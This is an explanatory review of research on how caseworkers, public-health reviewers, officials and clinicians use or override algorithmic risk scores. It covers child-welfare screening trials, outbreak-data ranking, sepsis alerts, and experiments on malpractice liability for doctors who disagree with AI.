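The notes also give some evidence of what the teams discussed. With the score available, teams mentioned siblings or custody for about 63% of children, compared with 59% without it. They used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", for about 69%, compared with 65%. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left teams freer to consider who was caring for the child and what had changed. The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams had long discussions or expressed uncertainty in their notes.

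The explanation is plausible, but the changes in wording are small and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. A team that sees a high score may use words like "prior" and "history" only because it is discussing the score. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that teams would have looked at the family's past after seeing any number on the screen.

Even so, the finding suggests how a score can be useful to people who do not follow it. In Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, giving radiologists a clinical history that the AI lacked did not detectably change the AI's effect. The Colorado teams may have gained more because they assessed the newest and most specific evidence themselves, without the software. They also discussed that evidence together, which Grimon and Mills suggest may have helped.

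### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

No group of families in the trial had decisions made by the algorithm alone, because state law does not allow it. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the comparison group. They ranked the children by score, assumed that the agency would investigate the top 30%, and divided the children into four groups:

| | High score: algorithm would investigate | Lower score: algorithm would not investigate |
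|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the upper right favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably benefited from an investigation. For the children in the lower left, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values.

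Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous estimate of how the algorithm would perform alone, unless the assumed benefit of an investigation was very large. The difference was not statistically significant at realistic values of that benefit. The calculation gives no reason to hand decisions to the algorithm, but it does not prove that the teams were better. It also assumes that every child gains equally from an investigation, except those with no measured harm left to prevent.

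The researchers then considered a less drastic change, in which an agency would investigate all the highest-scoring children as well as those its workers chose. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate, the later harm index averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool. The difference was again only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Teams who saw the score seem to have found many of the endangered children already, so a rule like Allegheny's mandatory label would have added little.

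### How firm the Colorado result is

Grimon and Mills had registered a list of hospital outcomes before the trial but had not specified how to combine them into an index. Researchers who can choose among several indexes may settle, even unintentionally, on one that gives a significant result. Four other ways of combining the records gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. An index based only on whether a child had each type of visit, not on how many, showed no significant effect.

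The estimates also changed between versions of the paper:

| | January 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Fall in the harm index, in standard deviations | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| Fall in injury visits | 29% | 21% |
| p-value for injury visits | Below 0.05 | 0.068 |

The earlier version counted only children who entered during the first year, a restriction the researchers had not planned in advance. Including everyone is safer, and it made the effect smaller. The decrease may have an innocent explanation, since children who entered late had less time to appear in the hospital records before the trial ended and every family became eligible for a score.

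The researchers also dropped 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. They say including these children had produced a misleading relationship between scores and investigations. Dropping them is reasonable if both groups were equally likely to go to such meetings, but it is another decision the researchers made after collecting the data.

Errors in the randomisation added to the uncertainty. A fault overwrote some families' assignments in the first months, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. The attempted repair assigned siblings separately if they had no recorded mother, and moved the whole family into the group with scores if any sibling was assigned to it. Three such siblings therefore had only a one-in-eight chance of staying in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, which should remove this bias.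 A further 80 children switched from the comparison group to the group with scores during the trial. Under a deliberately pessimistic assumption about these children, the effect on the harm index fell to 0.041 (p = 0.10).

The most dramatic claim is that the score prevented two-thirds of the cases in the top 1% of the harm index. That 1% is only about 47 of the 4,681 children, so a few severe cases in either group could change the result considerably.

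Based on the trial, the tool is unlikely to have done much harm on average, and it more likely than not had a modest benefit. But most of the evidence for how the tool worked comes from borderline results in the same trial, so another county would need to repeat the trial before agencies could count on a 21% fall in injuries.

### Race and income

Critics of these tools fear that agencies will use them to investigate even more poor and Black families. In Allegheny, the follow-up compared workers' decisions before and after the tool with what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the highest-scoring cases:

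| Share of referrals investigated | Before the tool | With the tool | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child recorded | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points both before and after the tool arrived, but would have been 15 under the algorithm alone. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods fell from five points to one, but the algorithm alone would have raised it to 11. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no sign that the tool had changed either gap.

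Workers achieved the smaller gaps by considering other information about the cases, not by overriding scores more readily for one group. However, the estimates for the algorithm alone use the faulty scores that workers saw, so a properly working algorithm might have produced different gaps. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault contributed to racial differences, because exposure to it varied by race. Once they accounted for that exposure and the details of each case, they could explain the gap between Black and white children with the same score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also describes research in which Allegheny workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

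The Colorado result is more striking but less certain. Without the score, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Among children with below-average scores, the gap was about 43 points, and that gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. Seeing a low score may have led teams to reconsider families they would otherwise have investigated.

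Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29% of the sample. If the 170 were split evenly between high and low scores, and between families with and without the tool, each of the four groups would have about 42 children. Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis used the full range of scores instead of dividing them into high and low. The estimated gap was also smaller in that analysis, but the change was not statistically significant. They found no measurable increase in harm to low-scoring Black children, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed an increase.

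In both the trial and the Allegheny data, an agency that followed the algorithm alone would have investigated more low-income children than its workers did. In Colorado, it would also have investigated more Hispanic children. The workers' decisions left a smaller gap in investigation rates between groups, but this is fairer only if the extra investigations would not have protected children. Grimon and Mills found no sign that those investigations would have reduced harm further.

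### Whether removal from home is a fair thing to predict

Both tools predict whether the agency will remove a child from home. During the years of the fault, Allegheny's tool also predicted another call to the hotline. Neither event is the same as maltreatment, because removal depends on what investigators find and decide, and a new call depends on who notices the family and reports them.

Developers use these outcomes partly because agencies record them reliably, while much abuse and neglect goes unreported. Grimon and Mills regard removal as a sign that a child was at high risk. Critics cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* argue that the child welfare system endangers families through excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools such as Allegheny's absorb those biases. They also say the software scores parents by their resemblance to people in earlier cases rather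 than by their own circumstances.

Suppose two families treat their children equally well, but one relies on public services and has frequent contact with professionals who must report suspected abuse or neglect. That family will probably attract more calls and investigations, and its children may be more likely to enter foster care. A model trained to predict removals could accurately give the family a higher score, although its children are in no greater danger.

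In Colorado's comparison group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, although the developers had not trained the model on hospital data. The pattern held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. The score therefore provides information about harm. But estimates that the algorithm alone would lead to extra investigations of low-income and Hispanic children suggest that the score might still overstate the danger to some groups.

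Even an accurate prediction of removal would not be enough to decide whether to investigate. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a score of 1. If a caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect, the agency should not investigate, even if the child's score is 20.

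## Public health agencies: outbreak data and officials' use of algorithmic advice

Outside child protection, there is much less direct evidence of deference in public health agencies than in hospitals, where researchers have planted errors, withheld scores at random and analysed logs of many thousands of alerts. In the most relevant account of outbreak surveillance, one research group evaluated its own software with a handful of reviewers. The main experiments on officials concern teachers' contracts, and studies of opioid and tuberculosis scores mostly measure something other than deference.

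### Millions of data points and a few reviewers

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University collects health data from local governments, hospitals, companies and surveys, and publishes it for health officials, forecasters and journalists. Its reviewers look for sudden changes that could signal an outbreak or a fault in the data. If a county reports a week's cases in one day, for example, the false spike can distort a forecast.

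*Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Delphi's daily intake grew more than a thousandfold in three years, to between 3 and 4 million data points. These come from 200,000 to 300,000 series, each tracking one measure in one place. Standard software checks each series separately, and at this scale it gave 14,000 to 20,000 points the same top priority. Reviewers preferred to look through the data by hand, which *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (2023) calls "unsystematic and expensive".

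Delphi's program, Outshines, ranks the points instead. In the version that Delphi used in 2023, it first predicts each value from the surrounding days and calculates how surprising the reported value is:

surprise = (unusual size of the prediction error for that series) × log(length of the series) × log(population)

The program then groups regions that share a parent, such as counties served by the same hospital network. For each group, it keeps only the most surprising value from each of the 14 days before the day in question and, where data exist, each of the 14 days after. With 369 groups and 28 days, this gives up to 10,332 values for each measure.

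Finally, the program scores each new point by the share of those values it exceeds, with a small adjustment for missing data. A point that exceeds 10,000 of the 10,332 values gets a score of about 0.97. Ordinary spikes score low because every value in the comparison was the most extreme in its group that day. In July and August 2023, an average of 21 points tied for first place each day, compared with about 14,000 under an earlier ranking method.

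### What reviewers see and how Delphi tested the system

In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues describe a later version with three reviewers. Reviewers can open each row of the ranked list to see a map and a graph, on which they can add figures for neighbouring, larger and smaller regions. A coloured strip shows how the scores changed over time, which matters because agencies often revise their data. Other panels show which regions and data sources have the most anomalies. Reviewers record the type of event, its severity and whether the highlighted point was its source.

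The group tested the ranking in several ways:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 experts ranked a small set of outliers by importance | Outshines separated important from unimportant ones with an accuracy of 0.95 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance); the next best combination of methods reached 0.78 |
| Daily use, compared with volunteers who had no detection software | 9.1 times as many events found per minute |
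| Top ten points, compared with ten random points from the older method's ties | About four times as many events |
| Later system, compared with browsing a dashboard | 54 times as many events recorded per minute |

The first test favoured Outshines because the researchers chose outliers that the program had already spread across its scale. The others measure how quickly reviewers find or record events, but a reviewer who accepted every highly ranked row would also be fast. Neither evaluation gave reviewers a shuffled ranking, which could have shown how far a row's position affects their judgement.

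Reviewers do not seem to have simply accepted the list. They marked some rows as non-events, and for about 14% of events they decided that the source was a nearby point rather than the highlighted one. They never corrected a record in the new system. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of few mistakes, but reviewers who trusted the ranking too much would also have had no reason to correct anything.

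### Events that nobody sees

A reviewer who examines 25 of 3.5 million data points sees one in 140,000. Suppose the data contain 40 real events and the ranking puts 15 of them in the top 25. A reviewer who judges all 25 points correctly still misses the other 25 events, and the records of the review contain no mistakes. When sepsis software fails to flag a patient, a nurse may still notice that the patient looks ill, but there may be nobody else to notice a low-ranked data point.

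In *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (2025), Joshi and colleagues reported that reviewers found about 200 significant events in 15 million new data points each week, but nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. They acknowledge that events reviewers never saw were far more common than events reviewers saw but misjudged.

The comparison with random ties suggests that the ties could contain many events. If the top ten points contained four events, ten random ties would contain about one, and 14,000 would contain about 1,400. Many of these events would be duplicates, because one outbreak or reporting fault can affect dozens of series. Still, reviewers could check only a tiny share of them.

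The ranking formula also affects which events reviewers miss. It multiplies how unusual a prediction error is by the logarithm of population, so an error in a county of 1,000 people must be twice as unusual as one in a county of a million to get the same result. The health departments and data users whom Delphi consulted feared that an opaque system would overlook less populous regions. The 2023 program also ranked turning points and trends longer than a week differently from the experts, so a slowly growing outbreak could rank too low. Delphi's experts accepted this because a more accurate method would have taken more computing.

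Reviewers decide each day how far down the list to read. Stopping after several uninteresting rows makes sense if the ranking is accurate, but Joshi and colleagues warn that it can also be a form of anchoring. Delphi's regional map may help, because it averages a week of scores from many sources and could draw attention to a place with no single high-ranking point. Checking a random sample of low-ranked points would show how often the ranking places important data too low, but reviewers would spend most of that time on uninteresting data.

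### Three experiments on public decisions

Officials also use algorithmic advice to make decisions about individual people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants played members of a school board who had to end the contract of one of three teachers. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

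The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence conflicted. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

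| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were not statistically significant. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. In every group, most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

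Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more than a human expert in the same situation. By that definition, someone who wrongly follows both at the same rate shows no automation bias. The experiments also had no correct answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, participants perhaps should have given them more weight than a short written evaluation, in which case some of their resistance was under-reliance.

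### When advice matches a stereotype

In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers wanted to know whether people follow advice more often when it fits a negative stereotype, a pattern they call selective adherence. Among participants of Dutch descent, these shares followed the score:

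| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens followed the score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3% overall, compared with 8.6%). This result is fragile because it was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). Most of the gap came from participants advised by consultants, although the difference between the two sources of advice could be due to chance. The teacher with the Moroccan surname also always had the lowest score, so the experiment cannot distinguish greater trust in the score from prejudice against the teacher.

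Civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They followed the score for 5.0% of teachers with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. They took the survey in February 2021, shortly after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials wrongly accused many families with dual nationality of fraud.

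Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Civil servants may also have avoided answers that looked discriminatory, especially in a survey run by a government-owned organisation. Tax authority employees checked the flagged applications by hand and still did not prevent the discrimination, so survey answers may predict behaviour at work poorly.

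These results apply only loosely to health agencies. The civil servants came from ministries, local government, water boards and defence, and each made one decision in an unfamiliar role. A Delphi reviewer judges points on a graph, which are less likely than a teacher's name to evoke stereotypes about people. Staff who review individual patients are closer to the school board's position. They may also use the same software every day, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience of a reliable system could increase deference.

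### Opioid risk scores

The US Veterans Health Administration estimates the risk of overdose, suicide-related events and other harm for every patient with an opioid prescription. Its STORM dashboard shows the score beside recommended safety measures and other treatments for pain. In March 2018 the agency began requiring its medical centres to review the care of patients in the top 1% of risk. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how researchers randomly assigned centres to extend these reviews to the top 5% after 9 or 15 months.

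*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2023) found that mandatory review reduced deaths from all causes. But *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), a secondary analysis of the same trial, found higher odds of death among high-risk patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

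The trial did not measure whether reviewers deferred to the score. Centres had the dashboard whether or not they had to review a patient, so the comparison tested the effect of the review rather than the score. Re-examining the prescriptions could have helped a patient even if the review team thought the score was wrong.

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* sets out the plan for a trial in primary care. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, some clinicians will see a flag on patients at high risk of overdose, some will see a flag with additional prompts, and others will provide usual care. The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3 for prescribing practices. The trial should show how much the flag changes prescribing on average, but not whether clinicians were right to follow it for particular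 patients.

Picco, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Prescription-Opioid-Related Risks Using Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs' Algorithms*, compared the patients whom a prescription-monitoring tool for pharmacists in Australia classed as at risk with those identified by a screening questionnaire. This comparison tests whether the two tools agree, but it doesn't show how pharmacists act on the results.

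Deferring to an inaccurate opioid risk score could harm patients whether the score is too low or too high. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, Epic's tool flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, or about 8%. The pain specialist Lynn Webster warns in the article that clinicians could feel falsely reassured about the rest. Webster also says that inflated scores from another tool, NarxCare, may lead doctors to abandon patients or force them to reduce their medication. These figures and warnings do not show how often clinicians follow a wrong score.

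### Computer-scored tuberculosis X-rays

Tuberculosis programmes may use software to read chest X-rays without any human reviewer. *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children* reports that the World Health Organization has conditionally recommended such software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. Researchers therefore often compare the software with human readers instead of studying the two together. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, for example, software caught 87% of tuberculosis cases, while ten radiologists reading separately caught an average of 76%. The software correctly cleared 70% of people without the disease, compared with 82% for the radiologists.

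Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *CheXaid*, did show physicians an algorithm's output. Thirteen South African physicians assessed patients with HIV, using an X-ray and clinical details such as temperature and blood counts. For some patients, they also saw the algorithm's estimate in one of five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with a visual explanation. Laboratory tests provided the correct diagnosis:

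| | Tuberculosis cases caught | People without tuberculosis cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| Physicians with the algorithm | 73% | 61% | 65% |
| Algorithm alone | 67% | 87% | 79% |

The physicians' accuracy rose only five percentage points with help from an algorithm that was far more accurate than they were, which suggests under-reliance. Rajpurkar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: physicians mistrusted the algorithm, were too confident in their own diagnoses, or were left unsure by the middle category, "possible". The study reports accuracy, not how often physicians changed their minds, so it does not measure deference directly.

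Among 1,000 patients like those in the test, of whom 412 would have tuberculosis, following the algorithm every time would lead to about 25 more missed cases but about 153 fewer false alarms than the assisted physicians' decisions. If missing a case is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, the physicians' decisions were better despite their lower accuracy. However, the difference in missed cases is uncertain because the study was small.

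### Forecasts for elected officials

In a large emergency, decisions may pass from health experts to governors, who can declare an emergency and redirect money but often have no public health training. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026), a viewpoint article from Johns Hopkins, describes how such officials might receive a model's output. In its illustrative case, a state health department forecasts demand for hospital beds two to four weeks ahead during the flu season. The forecasts appear on an emergency dashboard with uncertainty ranges, and epidemiologists check each one before it informs a daily report to the governor's office.

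A governor in this position relies on the epidemiologists' judgement as well as the model's forecast. If the epidemiologists defer to a wrong forecast, the governor receives the same mistake with expert approval and has little way to detect it. In Campbell's example, a more severe strain makes the model underestimate demand, and the epidemiologists notice within 48 hours. The example illustrates the purpose of the check, but it is not evidence that real reviewers would catch the error.

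Campbell also expects under-reliance. Without an agreed framework for using AI, elected officials may hesitate to support its recommendations, particularly under public scrutiny. Campbell does not measure either error but recommends that agencies compare decisions made with and without AI where possible. An agency could do this in a training exercise by withholding a forecast from some officials at random, which would be hard to justify in an emergency.

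## What clinicians say, and what courts and employers press them to do

Logs and experiments show what reviewers do with a score, but rarely why, or what they fear will happen if they decide against it. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed clinicians about this, often focusing on sepsis alerts. Others have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical malpractice suits, to learn what a doctor risks by disagreeing with software.

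### What users of two sepsis systems say

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, researchers interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital in 2018 and 2019. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, but this did not trouble them much. They had come to trust the system by seeing how it worked with their own patients, and many had started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it.

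Physicians said that when they disagreed with an alert, they relied on their own judgement because they, unlike the software, could see the patient. They accepted that an alert might bring another diagnosis to mind but did not regard this as influence. Yet a doctor who treats sepsis only because an alert brought it to mind has deferred to the alert, and may have been right to. Clinicians who say that software does not influence them may mean only that they do not follow it when they disagree with it.

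The developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, in response to clinicians' feedback, so that a doctor could check the patient for symptoms. Waiting makes an alert easier to believe, but also later and more likely to repeat what the doctor can already see. Clinicians said that trial evidence, or having dismissed an alert on a patient who turned out to have sepsis, would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared.

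Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital about Sepsis Watch, which shows each emergency patient's risk on a coloured card (*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, 2020). A nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the cards, reads the records of high-risk patients and phones the emergency physician, who decides what to do.

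The nurses thought the system was accurate, but the physicians trusted it less. One physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them. Another complaint was that ordering a blood culture reliably brought a call an hour later. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, the score may have reflected the physician's own suspicion, which would be a good reason to discount the call.

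The nurses avoided arguing with physicians. One explained that the physician knew the patient, while the nurse was only looking at a screen. Nurses also sometimes waited for more test results before calling, which delayed warnings the hospital wanted physicians to get early.

Both sets of interviews may make the systems look better than they are. Four of the 15 people interviewed at Duke had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the researchers helped invent its model. The TREWS researchers include staff of Bayesian Health, which has a licence for the technology. Clinicians who ignored either system also had less reason to volunteer for an interview.

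### Answers collected within hours of an alert

In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) avoided some of these problems by surveying clinicians at a Philadelphia teaching hospital about particular sepsis alerts soon after they appeared. The study covered 362 alerts over six weeks in late 2016. Nurses answered the first survey for half of the alerts, and physicians and other prescribers for 30%.

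| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses | Physicians and other prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new about the patient | 24% | 13% |
| Thought the patient had sepsis when the alert appeared | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

The prescribers seem to have relied on the alert too little. According to *Machine Learning to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2019), 29% of the patients whom the algorithm flagged had severe sepsis or septic shock, and its likelihood ratio was 13. Those figures imply that about 3% of all patients had either condition. An alert should therefore have raised the estimated risk almost tenfold for someone who knew nothing else about the patient.

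But the prescribers also knew other things about the patient. In *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, apparently an earlier summary of the same survey, clinicians who found the alerts unhelpful complained that known abnormalities and irrelevant findings had triggered them. A doctor who already suspects sepsis learns little from an alert based on the same evidence. The researchers did not ask clinicians to estimate the risk before each alert, so they could not distinguish sensibly discounting a redundant alert from under-reliance.

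### Why stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024, including the TREWS interviews. It grouped the influences on trust into eight themes, including transparency, training, reliability and clinicians' control over the tool. Health workers trusted a tool more if they had used it before or if trials and colleagues supported it. Opaque algorithms, poor training, disrupted routines and uncertainty about legal liability made them trust it less.

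Clinicians also trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. This means they will trust a score most when it adds least to what they already think, and may distrust it when it could correct a mistake.

Tun and colleagues report that 19 of the 27 studies used interviews to assess trust, and most of the others used rating scales. Neither method shows whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both trust and behaviour. The participants, mostly nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. The researchers suggest that people may accept advice they do not fully trust because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

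Low trust can accompany low reliance, as it did among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). When they began with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569. A questionnaire could reveal their low trust, but not that it made them miss far more right answers (1,245) than it helped them keep (487).

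Some of the Duke physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they watched a patient more closely, or ordered tests sooner, after a warning they did not believe. In the TREWS interviews, clinicians attributed their disagreements with the system to clinical judgement, but according to the hospital logs, staff were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts on evening and night shifts.

Stated trust also depends on how ill the imagined patient is. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and critical care clinicians in Atlanta. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, and 44% said so for critically ill ones. Most had never used AI at work, so most were predicting how they would behave. The FDA, however, expects more automation bias in urgent situations. Both could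 be true, because a doctor who trusts the software less in an emergency also has less time to check it.

Researchers have studied attitudes more than actions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported an increase in stated trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, but only 11 reported a favourable change in what clinicians did. Some of the others may not have measured behaviour.

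### Fear of having to justify an override

When the Duke nurses first phoned about Sepsis Watch, some physicians asked whether the calls were about lawsuits. They worried about malpractice claims if they didn't treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Trauma clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) feared that rejecting an AI's recommendation could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them, and one thought rejecting it would be especially hard for junior doctors. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar concerns about software that predicts suicide. One asked how they would defend a decision in court if something went wrong.

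None of these interviews shows how often fear changed a decision. But if jurors treat doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice, the fear is reasonable.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reports that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Its main figures come from an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The researchers used invented cases because courts have set few precedents on the question.

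Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case a patient suffered brain damage after a missed bleed, and in the other a patient died after a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. These were the results in the brain-bleed case that Brown and Axios report:

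| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | About 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In every version of a case, the radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan. Participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI flag than when the radiologist had no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

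Some of this difference is reasonable. A correct flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so missing the bleed afterwards may be less excusable. But the reason is weaker if the software often raises false alarms. If only one flag in 50 is correct, a careful radiologist will override most of them and occasionally be wrong.

Bettelheim reports that participants ruled against the radiologist less often when they knew the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people assume that AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. That assumption does not easily explain why rulings against the radiologist fell from half to a third, because in those versions the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps participants who learned that the AI's negative results are seldom wrong concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see.

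### A second look at the scan

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's procedure made a difference. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 people read about a brain bleed that a radiologist missed and an AI flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

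In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly plus or minus 11 points, against a gap of about 22.

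A second look therefore reduced blame to about the level found for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although the two studies asked slightly different questions. Hospitals that want to protect their radiologists might now require an unaided reading first. But deciding first did not clearly make the veterinary radiologists more accurate. The extra reading would take radiologists' time, and it could reduce a hospital's legal risk without improving diagnosis.

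### Advice about a chemotherapy dose

In the radiology experiments, the doctor's mistake was always to miss an abnormality, with or without the AI's agreement. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) instead tested reactions to a harmful treatment, with an invented case of ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. A sample of US adults rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

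Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because courts there appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received:

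| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recommended it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Recommended the other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Recommended it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Recommended the other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

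In the first study, the rating was 1.22 points higher when the doctor followed the AI's advice, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. People therefore gave more weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI than to whether the treatment was standard.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard their US result as a replication, and the four ratings fall in the same order as before. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. Both teams excluded many participants who failed checks of attention or understanding, and the later team analysed only 1,202 of its 2,291 US participants.

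A doctor who receives a recommendation can choose only whether to accept it. When the AI recommended standard treatment, all four groups thought accepting the advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, people in the later study judged the two choices about equally reasonable, while those in the first study slightly preferred acceptance. Legal scholars had expected standard care to protect a doctor who rejects unusual advice, but neither study found that it did.

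### How liability can reward deference

A radiologist has to decide before anyone knows the answer, while a juror learns about the case only after the patient has been harmed. The prospect of a lawsuit can change what the radiologist decides on the same evidence.

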